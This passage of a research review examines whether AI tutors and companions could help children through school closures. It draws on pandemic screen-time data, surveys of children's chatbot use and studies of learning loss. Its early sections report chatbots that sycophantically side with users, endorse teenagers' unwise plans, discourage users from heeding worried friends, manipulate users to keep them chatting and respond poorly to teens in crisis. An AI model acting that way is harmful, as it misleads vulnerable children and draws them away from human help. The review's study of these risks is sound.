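Chatbots tend to agree with their users partly because of how companies train them. People rate pairs of possible replies, and the company trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer, which is often the kind that tells them they are right. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. Nagata and colleagues cite experiments in which a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people more certain of their own position in a dispute and less willing to accept responsibility for it.

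A child who quarrels with a friend usually hears another side of the story, from the friend or from classmates who saw what happened. In lockdown she may hear only a chatbot's response to her account. If the chatbot sycophantically takes her side, she could lose the friendship, which she has few other ways to repair.

Chatbots may also agree to plans that an adult would stop. *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* tested ten chatbots with three fictional teenagers, each of whom proposed two unwise plans. One plan was to avoid all human contact for a month. The chatbots endorsed 19 of the 60 proposals, and none opposed every plan. During a lockdown, a teenager who was becoming withdrawn could find a plan to avoid people even easier to justify.

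Testers from Common Sense Media, posing as teenagers, told AI companions that their real friends were worried about how much they used the companions. The companions discouraged them from listening to those friends. In this way a companion displaces human contact through its advice, and the same could happen just as easily in a lockdown if the worried person were a parent.

Companies can also design companions to prolong conversations. The chatbot that De Freitas and colleagues built for their week-long experiment sent a message such as "Are you still there?" after two minutes of silence. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites an audit in which five of six commercial companion apps used emotional manipulation when users tried to say goodbye. A child at home would have to end the conversation herself unless a parent noticed, without the bell or teacher that would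 interrupt it at school.

*I am here for you* (2025) reports that a chatbot that talks like a friend appeals to adolescents, particularly those who are socially and emotionally vulnerable. The children most likely to need company may therefore also be the most attracted to these chatbots. Designers could use that appeal to send children back to people, for example by having the chatbot suggest ringing a friend, but a company that earns more from longer chats has little reason to do so.

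### Children in danger

While schools are closed, a child may tell an AI companion about a problem that a teacher would otherwise have noticed. Ryan Brewster and colleagues tested how 25 chatbots responded to simulated teenagers in crisis, in 75 conversations. Raters judged 63 per cent of the responses empathetic but only 47 per cent appropriate, according to HealthDay's *Companion chatbots have fewer safeguards for teens than general assistant chatbots*, so a child could easily mistake a sympathetic reply for a safe one.

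Companion chatbots did worse than general ones on all five measures, including recognising that the teenager needed a human professional. Even the general chatbots failed to suggest a helpline or similar service in about a quarter of conversations. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* reports that when a teenager described a sexual assault, one chatbot suggested that the victim's actions had attracted attention.

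Common Sense Media (2025) found that the main chatbots had since become much better at responding to suicidal thoughts but still missed signs of other conditions, such as eating disorders and psychosis. They did fairly well when a tester described a problem openly in a short exchange. Their performance dropped sharply in long conversations, according to Futurism's *Fundamentally Unsafe*, even though the testers used teenagers' accounts with parental controls where they could.

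That weakness matters more in a lockdown, when a child may talk to the same chatbot for hours and hint at a problem over several days. These tests all used invented teenagers and models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show how often current chatbots fail real children. Still, given the results, a government that plans to offer children a companion at home should first test how the chatbot handles long conversations and indirect hints, and whether it gets the child to a person who can help.

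## How much children would use AI in a crisis and whether the habit would last

Forecasting the effect of AI tutors and companions requires an estimate of how many children would use them during a school closure, and for how long. Pupils in most trials of AI tutors used them little, but those pupils had friends around them and a school day to fill their time. Children's screen use in 2020 is a better guide, because lockdown took away sport, clubs and visits but left them television, games and phones.

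### How much screen time rose

Madigan and colleagues combined 46 studies of 29,017 children and teenagers in *Assessment of Changes in Child and Adolescent Screen Time* (2022). Average daily screen time rose from 162 minutes before the pandemic by 84 minutes, or 52 per cent, during it. Among those aged 12 to 18, it rose by 110 minutes. Studies that asked about particular devices found increases of 44 minutes a day on phones and tablets and 46 on computers, all of which can now run a chatbot.

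Studies that questioned families both before and during the pandemic found that screen time rose by 65 minutes, while those that asked families to recall their earlier habits found a rise of 116 minutes. People remember screen time poorly, so the lower figure, about 40 per cent of the starting level, is probably more accurate.

Other reviews give somewhat different answers. *Beyond the pandemic* (Orgilés, Amorós-Reche and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 91 studies in which screen time rose from 2.7 to 4.4 hours a day. *Screen-viewing behaviours of children before and after the 2020–21 COVID-19 lockdowns* (Salway, Walker and colleagues, 2023) cites another in which screen time rose most among primary school children, by about an hour of leisure viewing a day, or 1.4 hours with schoolwork included. Madigan and colleagues found the largest rise among teenagers, so it is unclear which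 age group would turn to screens most in another closure. It is reasonable to expect an extra hour or so a day for both groups.

### Schoolwork, entertainment and friends

An AI program could take some of that extra hour from several activities, which did not grow equally. In *Trends in Screen Time Use Among Children During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Hedderson, Bekelman and colleagues (2023) asked the parents of 228 children in California, Colorado and South Dakota about each kind of screen use. The children were 4 to 12 years old at the start. The table shows average hours a day.

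| Activity | July 2019 to March 2020 | December 2020 to April 2021 | May to August 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homework and educational games | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Television and videos | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Other games and apps | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Video calls | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| All screen use | 4.4 | 6.6 | 6.1 |

The questionnaire predated the pandemic and had no question about remote lessons, so the true totals for 2020–21 were higher. More than half of the families earned at least $100,000 a year, and poorer children may have changed their habits differently.

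Time spent on homework on a screen tripled, most likely because schools sent work home. Time on games rose by about half, and television by only a seventh. Time on video calls doubled, but only to about 12 minutes a day, and the typical child still made hardly any. Teenagers used screens much more than that to keep up with friends. British 11- to 15-year-olds, for example, added half an hour a day of chatting on social media.

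These differences give a rough range for AI. American children spend about an hour with AI on a day when they use it, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute. If a closure increased AI use by the same proportion as television, that hour would become 69 minutes. It would become about an hour and a half if AI use grew like games, and three hours if it grew like homework on a screen. Three hours is unlikely for most children, because homework on a screen started from a very low level and teachers required it. An AI tutor could come closest to three hours if a school set daily tasks on it. Use of a companion that children opened by choice would probably grow more like games.

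### What lasted after schools reopened

Children kept more of their extra recreational screen time than of their extra educational screen time. After adjusting for age, Hedderson and colleagues found that educational screen time was 0.93 hours a day above its pre-pandemic level in the winter and spring of 2020–21, but 0.46 hours above it by the summer. The rise in recreational screen time shrank less, from 0.89 to 0.70 hours. Summer holidays probably account for some of the fall in educational screen time. Still, the pattern suggests that children would drop an AI tutor sooner than an AI companion once teachers took over again.

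In the Bristol area, most of the surge disappeared within months. Salway and colleagues compared 393 children aged 10 or 11, surveyed between May and December 2021, with 1,296 children of about the same age surveyed in 2017–18. Leisure viewing was 11 per cent higher on weekdays after the lockdowns (95 per cent confidence interval 9 to 14), or about 15 minutes a day. If these children had added an hour a day in lockdown, like the primary school children in the review, about a quarter of that increase remained. The two surveys asked different questions, which probably made the rise look smaller than it was.

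Bristol children's mix of screen activities changed far more than their total screen time. Television viewing, including streaming, was 68 per cent higher on weekdays, while other kinds of screen use fell. Television viewing rose more in homes where nobody had a degree (82 per cent, against 58 per cent in other homes). In interviews, families said that screens had become a habit during lockdown and that parents had to work to undo it. Similarly, the children who kept talking to a chatbot after a closure might be those whose parents had the least time to intervene.

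Results from southern Europe show a more lasting change. Orgilés and colleagues surveyed 1,248 parents in Italy, Spain and Portugal two weeks into lockdown and again in September 2023. They counted children who exceeded a daily limit of 60 minutes for the youngest group, 90 for the middle group and 120 for the oldest.

| Age | Over the limit before lockdown | In lockdown | In September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
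| 3 to 11 | 29% | 80% | 49% |
| 12 to 15 | 37% | 90% | 69% |
| 16 to 18 | 32% | 79% | 62% |

Three and a half years later, about 40 per cent of the rise remained among the youngest children and about 60 per cent among the two older groups. But parents gave the "before" figures from memory, and only 37 per cent of them answered the 2023 survey. A child can also move from just under a limit to just over it by watching ten more minutes, so these shares are a poor measure of how much time children added.

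American surveys of larger samples fall between these results. Between 2019 and 2021, daily entertainment screen time rose from 4 hours 44 minutes to 5 hours 33 minutes among tweens (ages 8 to 12), and from 7 hours 22 minutes to 8 hours 39 minutes among teenagers, according to Common Sense Media's *Kids' Media Use Accelerated Rapidly During the Pandemic* (2022). By 2026, it was about five hours for tweens and eight for teenagers (Common Sense Media, 2026). If these rounded figures are taken literally, tweens kept about a third of the rise and teenagers half. The 2026 survey started at age nine instead of eight.

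Younger American children do not seem to have kept any pandemic-era increase in screen time. Daily screen time among those aged eight and under has stayed at about 2.5 hours, although gaming time has risen by 65 per cent since 2020, according to Common Sense Media's *Digital Childhood Starts at Age Two* (2025).

Some of the lasting increase would have happened without a pandemic, because children use screens more as they get older. *Effects of the COVID-19 pandemic on the physical activity and screen time* reports that Swedish children's weekly screen time rose from 20.7 hours at age 11, in 2019, to 30.1 hours at age 13, in 2021, an increase of about 80 minutes a day. Salway and colleagues found that Bristol children's weekday viewing rose by 47 minutes between the ages of 9 and 11, before the pandemic. Ageing could therefore explain more than half of the Swedish rise.

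Screen use was also changing for other reasons. HealthDay's *Pandemic spurred increase in screen time among children, teens* reports that a review of 60 studies found rising, stable and falling trends before the pandemic and a sharp rise afterwards. That makes it harder to attribute the whole increase to an existing trend. School-age children probably kept between a quarter and a half of the screen time they added in lockdown, and teenagers kept more than younger children.

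### How many children use AI now

In March 2020, most children already had televisions and games, and lockdown led them to use both more. A crisis now would increase their use of AI in the same way, because many already use chatbots. The newest figures come from Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator. Its *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), published in November, reports that a larger share of children than of adults use chatbots. The survey covered 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 in August and September. Among those who used the internet, 81 per cent had used a chatbot in the previous six months, according to Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026).

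However, Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives the 81 per cent figure only for 11- to 17-year-olds, so use among younger British children is less certain. It also reports that 35 per cent of the children who use chatbots do so every day.

Only 9 per cent of the British children who used chatbots said they did so for company or someone to talk to, compared with 53 per cent for schoolwork. Surveys in other countries found much more personal use. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed 1,950 children in February and March 2026 for *Talking to machines*, and Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports a survey of 1,204 American children in March.

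| Country and ages | Had used AI | Of the users, how many had used it for company or feelings |
|---|---|---|
| UK, 8 to 17 | 81% (chatbots, in six months) | 9% for company or someone to talk to |
| Australia, 10 to 17 | 78% (AI assistants) | 22% to chat about feelings or challenges |
| US, 9 to 17 | 86% (any AI) | 37% to discuss feelings or personal problems |

The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference. A girl who asks ChatGPT why her friend is ignoring her has discussed a personal problem, but she may not think of the chatbot as company. The American figure of 86 per cent also includes children who had only seen AI summaries in search results, and 67 per cent had used a chatbot.

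Products sold as companions account for little of this use. Of the Australian children, 8 per cent had ever used one, but half of those who had used a general assistant had done so for a personal or social reason, such as getting advice on what to do in a situation. During a school closure, most children looking for company would therefore probably open the chatbot they already use for homework.

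Children who struggle use AI more. In the American survey, 56 per cent of children who found it hard to focus on school assignments used AI for schoolwork at least weekly, compared with 45 per cent of other children. About 54 per cent of daily users felt lonely at least some of the time, against 33 per cent of those who used AI less than once a month or never. As with the Ontario pupils, either the loneliness or the AI use could have come first.

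The same figures give a rough estimate of how many more children would turn to AI if a closure made them lonelier. Among American AI users who were often or sometimes lonely, 45 per cent had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, compared with 31 per cent of those who were hardly ever lonely. The overall share was 37 per cent, which implies that about 43 per cent of users were often or sometimes lonely. If a closure raised that to 65 per cent, and lonely children kept using AI at the same rate, the share discussing their problems with AI would rise only from 37 to about 40 per cent. A closure could have a bigger effect on how often children have these conversations, and children suddenly separated from their friends may behave differently from those who were already lonely.

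In Internet Matters' *Me Myself AI* (2025), 15 per cent of children who had used chatbots said they would rather talk to one than to a real person. Among vulnerable children, 16 per cent said they used chatbots because they wanted a friend. Such children might increase their use most in a crisis, and they would have the least reason to stop when it ended.

Most children are much less attached to AI. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that only 11 per cent of American teenage users and 15 per cent of tween users enjoyed it "a lot". AI had the widest gap between use and enjoyment of any medium in the survey. Asked to name the one platform they could not live without, 4 per cent of the young people chose ChatGPT, while 66 per cent of tweens and 32 per cent of teenagers chose YouTube. The institute suggests that children may think of a chatbot as a tool. If so, a bored child in lockdown would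 be more likely to spend the afternoon watching videos than talking to a chatbot, unless companies make chatbots more entertaining.

### The Gulf school closures of 2026

School closures since 2023 could provide more direct evidence, because many of the affected children already had chatbots. After war involving the United States, Israel and Iran began on 28 February 2026, missile and drone attacks spread to the Gulf states. Schools there closed or moved online, and some authorities postponed or cancelled major exams, according to *Crisis Spotlight*, a briefing from INEE, a network of organisations that work on education in emergencies.

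The United Arab Emirates moved lessons online on 2 March. It brought the spring break forward to 22 March, then extended distance learning to 3 April and again to 17 April, as Khaleej Times' *Distance learning extended* (2026) reports. Secondary pupils at two Dubai schools had seven periods of live lessons a day, with breakout rooms for group work and recordings for anyone who missed a class. Younger children had shorter live sessions and more off-screen tasks, and teachers held small seminars and one-to-one check-ins.

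None of the school leaders quoted in the article mentioned AI. They described much more live teaching than most British pupils received in 2020. An AI tutor would add far less for children in schools like these, who would have a teacher on screen for most of the day, than for a child with a worksheet. The schools also arranged breaks and offline work to limit screen fatigue, and using a chatbot in the evening would add to an already long day at a computer.

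These accounts can't show how much children used chatbots on their own initiative, because pupils may often have asked ChatGPT for help during lessons without their head teacher knowing. The leaders also had good reason to present their schools as well prepared, and their pupils probably had better equipment than children in poorer families. INEE asks governments in the region to improve digital access for lower-income households and for pupils with disabilities, which suggests that some children were left out.

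Measuring what pupils learned will be difficult because cancelled exams left a gap in the 2026 results. A UNESCO report on how the crisis affected education in the Gulf is forthcoming, according to INEE. The most useful additional data would be records of how often pupils used chatbots before and after 2 March, together with test scores from schools elsewhere that stayed open. Test scores alone would not show whether AI had helped, because the pupils who used it also had live teachers.

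### Young people uprooted or exposed to war

Young Ukrainians abroad are the clearest case of children turning to AI for company after a crisis cut them off from other people. KIND's *How Children Displaced from Ukraine Use and View AI* (2026) describes focus groups with 27 people aged 14 to 21 in Poland and Slovakia, and discussions with 14 people involved in child protection. The young people used AI mainly for education, creative projects and entertainment.

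Some displaced Ukrainian children turned to AI when they felt lonely or needed someone to talk to, according to Terre des Hommes Netherlands' *Displaced Ukrainian children use AI every day but overestimate existing safeguards*. Child protection specialists linked this to broken support networks, language barriers and a shortage of trusted adults nearby. A lockdown also separates children from friends and trusted adults, but they stay at home, among people who speak their language.

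Focus groups with 27 people can show that this happens and why, but not how common it is. The study has no matching group of young people who stayed in Ukraine or grew up in Poland, and many children who have never been displaced also use chatbots for company. It also doesn't show that AI made these young people less lonely. The participants warned that AI could not replace human relationships and worried that relying on it would reduce face-to-face contact. They also said they would not know where to report harm from AI, which would be a problem in any crisis that had cut children off from teachers.

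A larger study, Shoshani and Kor's *A Longitudinal Study of the Associations Between War Exposure, Psychiatric Symptoms* (2026), surveyed 1,646 teenagers in southern Israel shortly after war began in October 2023 and again in June 2024. It did not measure changes in chatbot use, but it found that screen time rose significantly between the surveys, especially on the internet and social media. This rise was associated with greater exposure to violence and worsening psychiatric symptoms.

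The first survey came after the war had started, so the study missed any jump in screen use in the opening days. It does show that screen use can keep growing for eight months in a prolonged crisis. The link with symptoms may exist because distressed teenagers went online for relief or news, or because what they saw there made them feel worse. Social media puts teenagers in touch with other people, so the study gives little reason to assume a chatbot would have attracted them as strongly.

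Judging by the two studies together, some young people would probably turn to AI for company during a long crisis, particularly if they had lost trusted adults as well as friends. The surveys from ordinary times and the rise in screen time during lockdown are still better guides to how many would, because the two studies give no basis for a percentage.

### Devices, age limits and services that close

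Children's use of AI in a crisis would depend on their access to devices. Common Sense Media's October 2026 survey found that smartphone ownership among American children nearly doubles between the ages of 9 and 10, passes half at 11 and is almost universal by 17. Younger children would usually have to borrow a device, perhaps from a parent who needs it for work. Phone ownership is fairly even across income levels, but poorer children have less access to computers. A poorer teenager could probably talk to an AI companion but might have to do maths with an AI tutor on a phone's small screen.

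Even in a rich country, a few children have no device. When Salway and colleagues surveyed 10- and 11-year-olds in Bristol in 2021, 94 per cent had access to a computer, phone, tablet or games console. A free AI subscription would not help the other 6 per cent. Most chatbots run on a company's servers, so they would not help children without an internet connection either. In a war or natural disaster, power cuts could also stop children who normally have AI from using it. The recorded lessons that Bangladeshi children played over basic mobile phones would reach more of these families.

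Many children have used AI chatbots before reaching the usual minimum age of 13. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that 36 per cent of American 9-year-olds and 55 per cent of 11-year-olds had done so. Children can easily get around the limit, but schools may still have to follow it. A teacher can't reasonably tell a class of nine-year-olds to use a service whose terms exclude them, so if schools closed suddenly, the children who used it would be those whose parents allowed it or did not notice.

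In December 2025, Australia became the first country to ban social media for under-16s, and Denmark, France and the UK have since announced similar restrictions, according to Techdirt's *Screen Time Guidelines For Kids Is Changing* (2026). These restrictions target social media, not AI companions, but they could still affect companion use. Extending them to companions would reduce uptake if companies could enforce them. If chatbots stayed open to children, a 14-year-old who could neither visit friends nor reach them on social media would have more reason to talk to one. Australia's eSafety regulator has also started to examine companions, and in October 2025 it required four providers to explain how they were meeting the government's safety expectations.

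A service can also fail while children depend on it. Character.AI, one of the best-known companion services, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, and a buyer won its platform at auction in early December, subject to court approval. The company says that the service will keep running but that the accounts and data of users under 18 will not transfer, so teenagers would lose their past conversations there.

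During a closure, losing an AI tutor would do less harm than losing a companion. A new tutor could test the pupil for a few minutes and carry on teaching fractions, whereas a child who had confided in one companion for months would have to start again with one that knew nothing about her. In the American survey of March 2026, 20 per cent of children who used AI said that going without it for a month would be hard, as did 42 per cent of daily users. Of the children who used it for homework, 16 per cent had trouble starting or finishing their work without it.

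## Why pandemic data are a weak basis for prediction

A girl who fell behind in maths in 2020 had lost her daily lessons, but she may also have caught COVID-19, lost a grandmother or spent months at home with a father who had just lost his job. An AI tutor could make up for some of the missed lessons but not for the rest. A forecast that attributes her whole setback in maths to the school closure will therefore overstate how much of it any substitute for school could reverse.

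### Separating closures from the rest of the pandemic

The German and Californian studies of mental health separated the effects of closures from those of the rest of the pandemic by comparing pupils who returned to school at different times. Sweden allows a similar test for learning because some of its schools never closed. It kept schools open for younger children and, in grades 7 to 9 (roughly ages 13 to 16), increasingly let local organisers decide when to teach remotely.

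In *Just the right amount of caution?*, Hall, Lindskog and Lundin (2025) used a survey of head teachers to find out how many weeks each of 819 schools had taught remotely. They compared how ninth-graders' national test scores changed from before the pandemic to 2022 and 2023 in schools that had taught remotely and in schools that never had. Pupils at the schools that taught remotely tended to have better-educated parents, and fewer of them needed special support. To correct for such differences, the researchers gave more weight to pupils in the other schools who resembled those taught remotely.

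The study found no sign of harm from remote teaching. Among pupils who finished ninth grade in 2022, those whose schools had taught remotely for six weeks or more scored 0.035 SD higher than expected. This could be due to chance, but the margin of error rules out a loss of more than about 0.03 SD. The gain was larger for pupils who finished in 2023, at 0.059 SD, perhaps because schools that were used to online lessons could keep teaching pupils who were isolating at home. That gain was not statistically significant without the weighting, so the study is better evidence that remote teaching did no harm than that it helped.

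Conditions in Sweden were unusually good. Affected year groups averaged about five weeks of remote teaching, mostly in live lessons, and many schools alternated it with days in class. Three-quarters of pupils in these grades already had a laptop from their school in 2018. Pupils also had about a year or more to catch up before the tests. The study therefore shows how well human teachers can teach remotely for a few weeks, but it doesn't show what happens to children who spend a year with worksheets.

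Sweden's results in the 2022 PISA tests fell by more than the OECD average, although only 15 per cent of its pupils said their school building had closed for more than three months, compared with an OECD average of 51 per cent, The Local reports. Hall and colleagues conclude that remote teaching was not the main cause. Absence is one possible cause, because Sweden told pupils and teachers to stay at home with any symptoms, and many more of them missed school than usual.

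The evidence on younger Swedish children conflicts. *No learning loss in Sweden during the pandemic* (Hallin, Danielsson and colleagues) found no fall in reading scores among 97,073 pupils in grades 1 to 3. But Sweden's results in an international reading test fell in 2021, according to The Local's *Swedish reading skills fell in 2021 despite decision to keep schools open* (2023). The national education agency blamed both the pandemic and a growing number of pupils who do not speak Swedish at home. Hallin and colleagues conclude that open schools benefited pupils, but they can't measure how much because their data include no closed schools.

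Comparisons of closures of different lengths also give mixed results. Hall and colleagues cite studies from Australia and Finland in which pupils whose schools closed for longer did no worse than others. In a Brazilian study they cite, remote teaching led to large falls in scores and more pupils dropping out, and in an American one it widened the gaps between richer and poorer schools. *No Evidence of a Major Learning Slide* reports that Danish eighth-graders, who spent 22 weeks at home, lost three percentile points in reading, while pupils in grades 2 and 4, who spent eight weeks at home, gained about five. Chalkbeat's *Test scores are down, but experts don’t know exactly why* (2026) points out that American schools that closed for longer tended to see bigger falls in scores, but that those that reopened quickly also saw large falls.

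The damage from a closure therefore seems to depend heavily on its length and on what replaces lessons. The average pandemic loss is probably too high an estimate for a short closure with live online teaching, which would also make any estimate of what AI could recover too high. The average may be too low for a long closure with little teaching.

### Scores that were already falling

Many studies compare children tested during or after the pandemic with other children tested before it. In these cohort comparisons, a trend that began before the pandemic can look like an effect of it.

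Suppose a country's average maths score falls by 2 points a year, from 288 in 2015 to 280 in 2019, and then drops to 268 in 2022. Comparing 2019 with 2022 puts the pandemic's effect at 12 points. But if the earlier decline would have continued without the pandemic, the 2022 score would have been 274, and the pandemic accounts for only 6 of those points.

Because of this error, a forecast about AI would overstate the loss that a perfect replacement for school could prevent, giving 12 points instead of 6. It would also understate how effective a tutor is, since one that raised scores by 3 points would seem to make up a quarter of the loss instead of half.

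American scores come close to this example. In *Puzzling Over Declining Academic Achievement*, Wyckoff reports that maths scores for eighth-graders at the 10th percentile fell by 12.0 points between 2019 and 2024. Wyckoff found that the 2013 to 2019 trend, had it continued, would alone have produced 5.6 points of that fall, or 47 per cent.

That calculation assumes the decline would have continued at the same rate for another five years. Wyckoff considers possible causes, including school funding cuts, weaker school accountability and the spread of smartphones, but finds too little evidence to say how much each one mattered. If some of them were fading by 2019, the calculation understates the pandemic's share of the decline. Tom Kane, a Harvard economist who works on the Education Scorecard, described the pandemic as "the mudslide that followed seven years of erosion" (Donald, 2026, *U.S.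 student achievement was falling long before pandemic, study finds*).

Test scores vary from year to year even when there is no trend. In September 2020, slightly more French 11-year-olds reached a satisfactory level in language and maths than the year before, while pupils in the German state of Baden-Württemberg did slightly worse in arithmetic and slightly better in reading. *A dashboard for the evaluation of the effect of school closures* notes that scores in both places had changed by similar amounts in earlier years. A researcher with only two rounds of tests could mistake these ordinary changes for effects of lockdown.

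Frequent measurements help show whether a trend changed during the pandemic. Scottish health visitors, who are nurses or midwives with extra training, check children's development at 13 to 15 months and again at 27 to 30 months. *COVID-19 public health and social measures (PHSM) and early childhood developmental concerns* (Hardie, Marryat and colleagues, 2025) used records of 257,532 children to calculate the weekly share with a developmental concern from January 2019 to August 2023. It then tested whether that share rose faster after restrictions began in March 2020 than it had before.

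The share of children affected rose by an extra 0.091 percentage points a week at the younger check and 0.076 at the older one. Over the 72 weeks of restrictions, this adds up to 6.6 and 5.5 more children in every 100. However, the trend before the pandemic covers only about 15 months, a short period from which to predict the next three years.

When restrictions ended in August 2021, the share of children with concerns stopped rising at the older check but kept rising at the younger one. Nearly all the children who had the younger check in 2023 were born after that date, so their own time under restrictions can hardly explain the continued rise. Without the 2023 data, which contain an unexplained jump, the rise at the younger check also stopped at about the time restrictions ended. Restrictions probably caused some of the increase, but something else must have added to it.

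### Who judged the children and who went missing

Hardie and colleagues suggest that health visitors and parents who worried about isolated toddlers may have been quicker to raise a concern, which would make the pandemic look more harmful than it was. The infant questionnaires have a similar weakness because parents usually fill them in, a limitation Hessami and colleagues acknowledge in their review.

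Worry seems to explain only part of the rise. In the American study of 50,205 young children, parents' worries about their child increased only slightly during the pandemic, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Study Finds COVID-19 Pandemic Led to Some, But Not Many, Developmental Milestone* (2024). The rise in language problems that doctors found in Kobe also suggests that worry is not the full explanation. Some parents could even have missed a delay because they never met other toddlers to compare their child with.

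Reviews of results from the same questionnaire disagree about communication. Hessami and colleagues found more babies with low scores, while *Effects of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Early Childhood Development and Mental Health* found average scores 0.27 SD higher than before the pandemic. Both could be right if most children improved a little while a minority fell behind. But the second result has a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.63, and the underlying studies differ greatly, so it is weak evidence of any improvement.

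The way adults checked or tested children also changed. Scottish health visitors did many checks by phone or video, especially in the first lockdown. If this had made them record more concerns, the share of children with concerns should have jumped in April 2020, but it rose gradually. In Sweden, teachers seem to have marked more leniently during the pandemic, which would hide a loss from anyone relying on school grades. Hall and colleagues used national test scores for that reason, but Sweden cancelled those tests in 2020 and 2021, so their study had no results from when most of the remote teaching took place.

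Absences from tests usually make learning losses look too small, because poorer and weaker pupils are the most likely to be absent. Suppose 10 per cent of pupils, whose scores average 1 SD below the mean, take the test before a school closure but not after it. The average among the remaining pupils would be 0.11 SD higher even if nobody had learned anything. That would hide most of the 0.14 SD loss that Betthäuser and colleagues estimated.

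Health records have gaps too. Israel has data on more than a million young children, but *Trends in developmental milestone attainment among Israeli children between 2019 and 2024* reports that families' visits to the country's clinics were irregular between March and October 2020. Researchers would most want to know how toddlers were doing during those months.

Screen time is also hard to measure. Most pandemic figures come from parents or children, who have to guess how long a child spent on several devices. If they always report 80 per cent of the true time, a rise of 100 minutes appears as 80. If lockdown made parents notice screens more, the reported rise could be too large. The recall studies that Madigan and colleagues pooled probably overstated the rise.

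Device logs record minutes more exactly than reports do. But a tablet's log leaves out television, and it doesn't show which child was using the tablet or whether anyone was watching. For AI, the chatbot's own records would be the most useful, since they could show how often a child wrote to it and when she stopped. Without such records, a forecast of chatbot use based on reported screen time could be too high or too low.

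### Which studies exist and which do not

Betthäuser and colleagues assessed 61 studies of learning loss for risk of bias. They rated the risk low in 15 per cent, moderate in 30 per cent, serious in 25 per cent and critical in 30 per cent. They excluded the 19 studies in the critical group, many of which compared only two points in time or used whichever schools were easiest to reach. Two of the 19 came from the search of academic databases, and the rest came from sources such as preprint sites and policy websites, where much of the early evidence appeared. Forecasters who had to work quickly in 2020 and 2021 would have relied on many studies of this kind.

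Some researchers may also leave studies that find no loss unpublished, which would make the average loss too large. To check for this, Betthäuser and colleagues looked at results near the usual threshold for statistical significance. If researchers or journals had favoured significant results, there would be an unusual number just above the threshold and a gap just below it, but the team found neither.

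Studies of early development show a similar pattern. Hardie and colleagues found 29 earlier studies that examined children's development in relation to the pandemic or its restrictions, and 21 of them reported worse outcomes. Six of the eight largest did (75 per cent), about the same share as among the others (71 per cent). This suggests that alarming results did not make small studies much easier to publish, because the large ones should then have reported worse outcomes less often.

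A more serious gap is the lack of studies from poorer countries. Only eight of the 291 estimates that Betthäuser and colleagues collected come from middle-income countries, and none come from low-income ones. Their review also left out studies in languages such as Portuguese, Arabic and Chinese. Di Pietro covered only OECD countries and acknowledges that this misses pupils in poorer countries, who were especially likely to lack devices and internet access. Losses there were probably larger than average, so the pooled figures are likely to understate how much a long school closure would harm most of the world's children.

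The evidence on remedies has the opposite gap, because most of the phone-tutoring trials took place in poorer countries, as did the trial of Gemini in Sierra Leone. Dividing a gain measured in Uganda by a loss measured in the Netherlands doesn't show how much of the loss a remedy would recover in either country.

### Carrying results from one population to another

Even perfect data from 2020 would describe only 2020. To apply them to another crisis, a forecaster needs to know which differences between the two crises would change the result. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) presents a formal method for answering this question, called transportability. In its simplest example, a treatment is tested in Los Angeles, and somebody wants to apply the results to New York, where people are older on average. If the trial measured the treatment's effect at each age, and people of the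 same age respond alike in both cities, the overall effect in New York is the average of those effects, weighted by the share of New Yorkers at each age.

The same calculation applies to children. Suppose an AI tutor raises scores by 0.12 SD among teenagers and by 0.02 SD among younger pupils, in a trial where three-quarters of the pupils are teenagers. The average gain is 0.095 SD. If teenagers make up only a quarter of the pupils in a later school closure, the expected gain falls to 0.045 SD, even though the tutor's effect on each age group is unchanged.

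Weighting can go wrong when a characteristic is only a sign of the one that matters. In Pearl and Bareinboim's second example, language skill stands in for age, which nobody recorded. The Los Angeles result needs adjustment if New Yorkers are more skilled because they are older, but not if they learn the language earlier. The data on skill look the same either way, so a forecaster has to know why the cities differ.

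Laptops are an example of this problem in forecasts about school closures. Children who had their own laptop in 2020 may have lost less learning because of the laptop, or because families who could afford one also had more time and space for lessons. A government could expect donated laptops to reduce the loss if the laptops themselves helped, but they would change little if the difference came from time and space at home. The Dutch results suggest that the second explanation is at least partly right.

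A third kind of difference arises after children get the tool. An AI tutor works partly by getting a child to practise, and a child at home may practise far less than one in a timetabled lesson. Pearl and Bareinboim show that a forecaster can sometimes adjust for this by combining the effect at each level of practice with how much children in the new setting practise. But data on practice in that setting don't exist before the closure starts. The forecaster also needs to know the effect of practice itself, which is hard to separate from the effect of keenness because keen pupils both practise more and learn more.

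The table applies this reasoning to a future closure.

| Difference from 2020 | Why it would change the result | Can existing data adjust for it? |
|---|---|---|
| A different mix of ages | Younger and older children lose different things and use AI differently | Yes, where studies report results by age |
| A longer or shorter closure | Losses depend on time out of school | Roughly, for lengths already seen |
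| Better online lessons | AI has less to add | Partly, using countries such as Sweden |
| Most children already use chatbots | Children would have some AI help without a new programme | No, because almost none had it in 2020 |
| Danger, power cuts or flight from home | Children may be unable to study or use a device | Hardly, because most lockdown data come from safe homes with electricity |

Each "yes" in the table depends on the assumption that something stays the same, such as how a teenager responds to a tutor. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers usually "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", listing threats to a result instead of stating what must be true for it to carry over. They add that no result can transfer between two settings if everything about them might differ.

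Statisticians dispute how new this approach is. In *“The Book of Why” by Pearl and Mackenzie* (2019), which discusses a later book by Pearl, Andrew Gelman objected that statisticians already had ways to adjust for differences between populations. One is poststratification, which weights the result for each group by the group's size in the new population, as in the example about teenagers. The dispute matters little for a forecast about closures, where the main difficulty is that nobody has measured some of the relevant groups.

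### A world with AI, and crises without a virus

Children in 2020 could not talk to a modern AI tutor or companion, so pandemic data contain no estimate of AI's effect, and weighting the data cannot produce one. The estimate has to come from later trials in open schools. Video tutoring in Italy helped about as much in maths during closures as afterwards, but this gives only limited support for applying results from those trials to closures, because the tutors were human.

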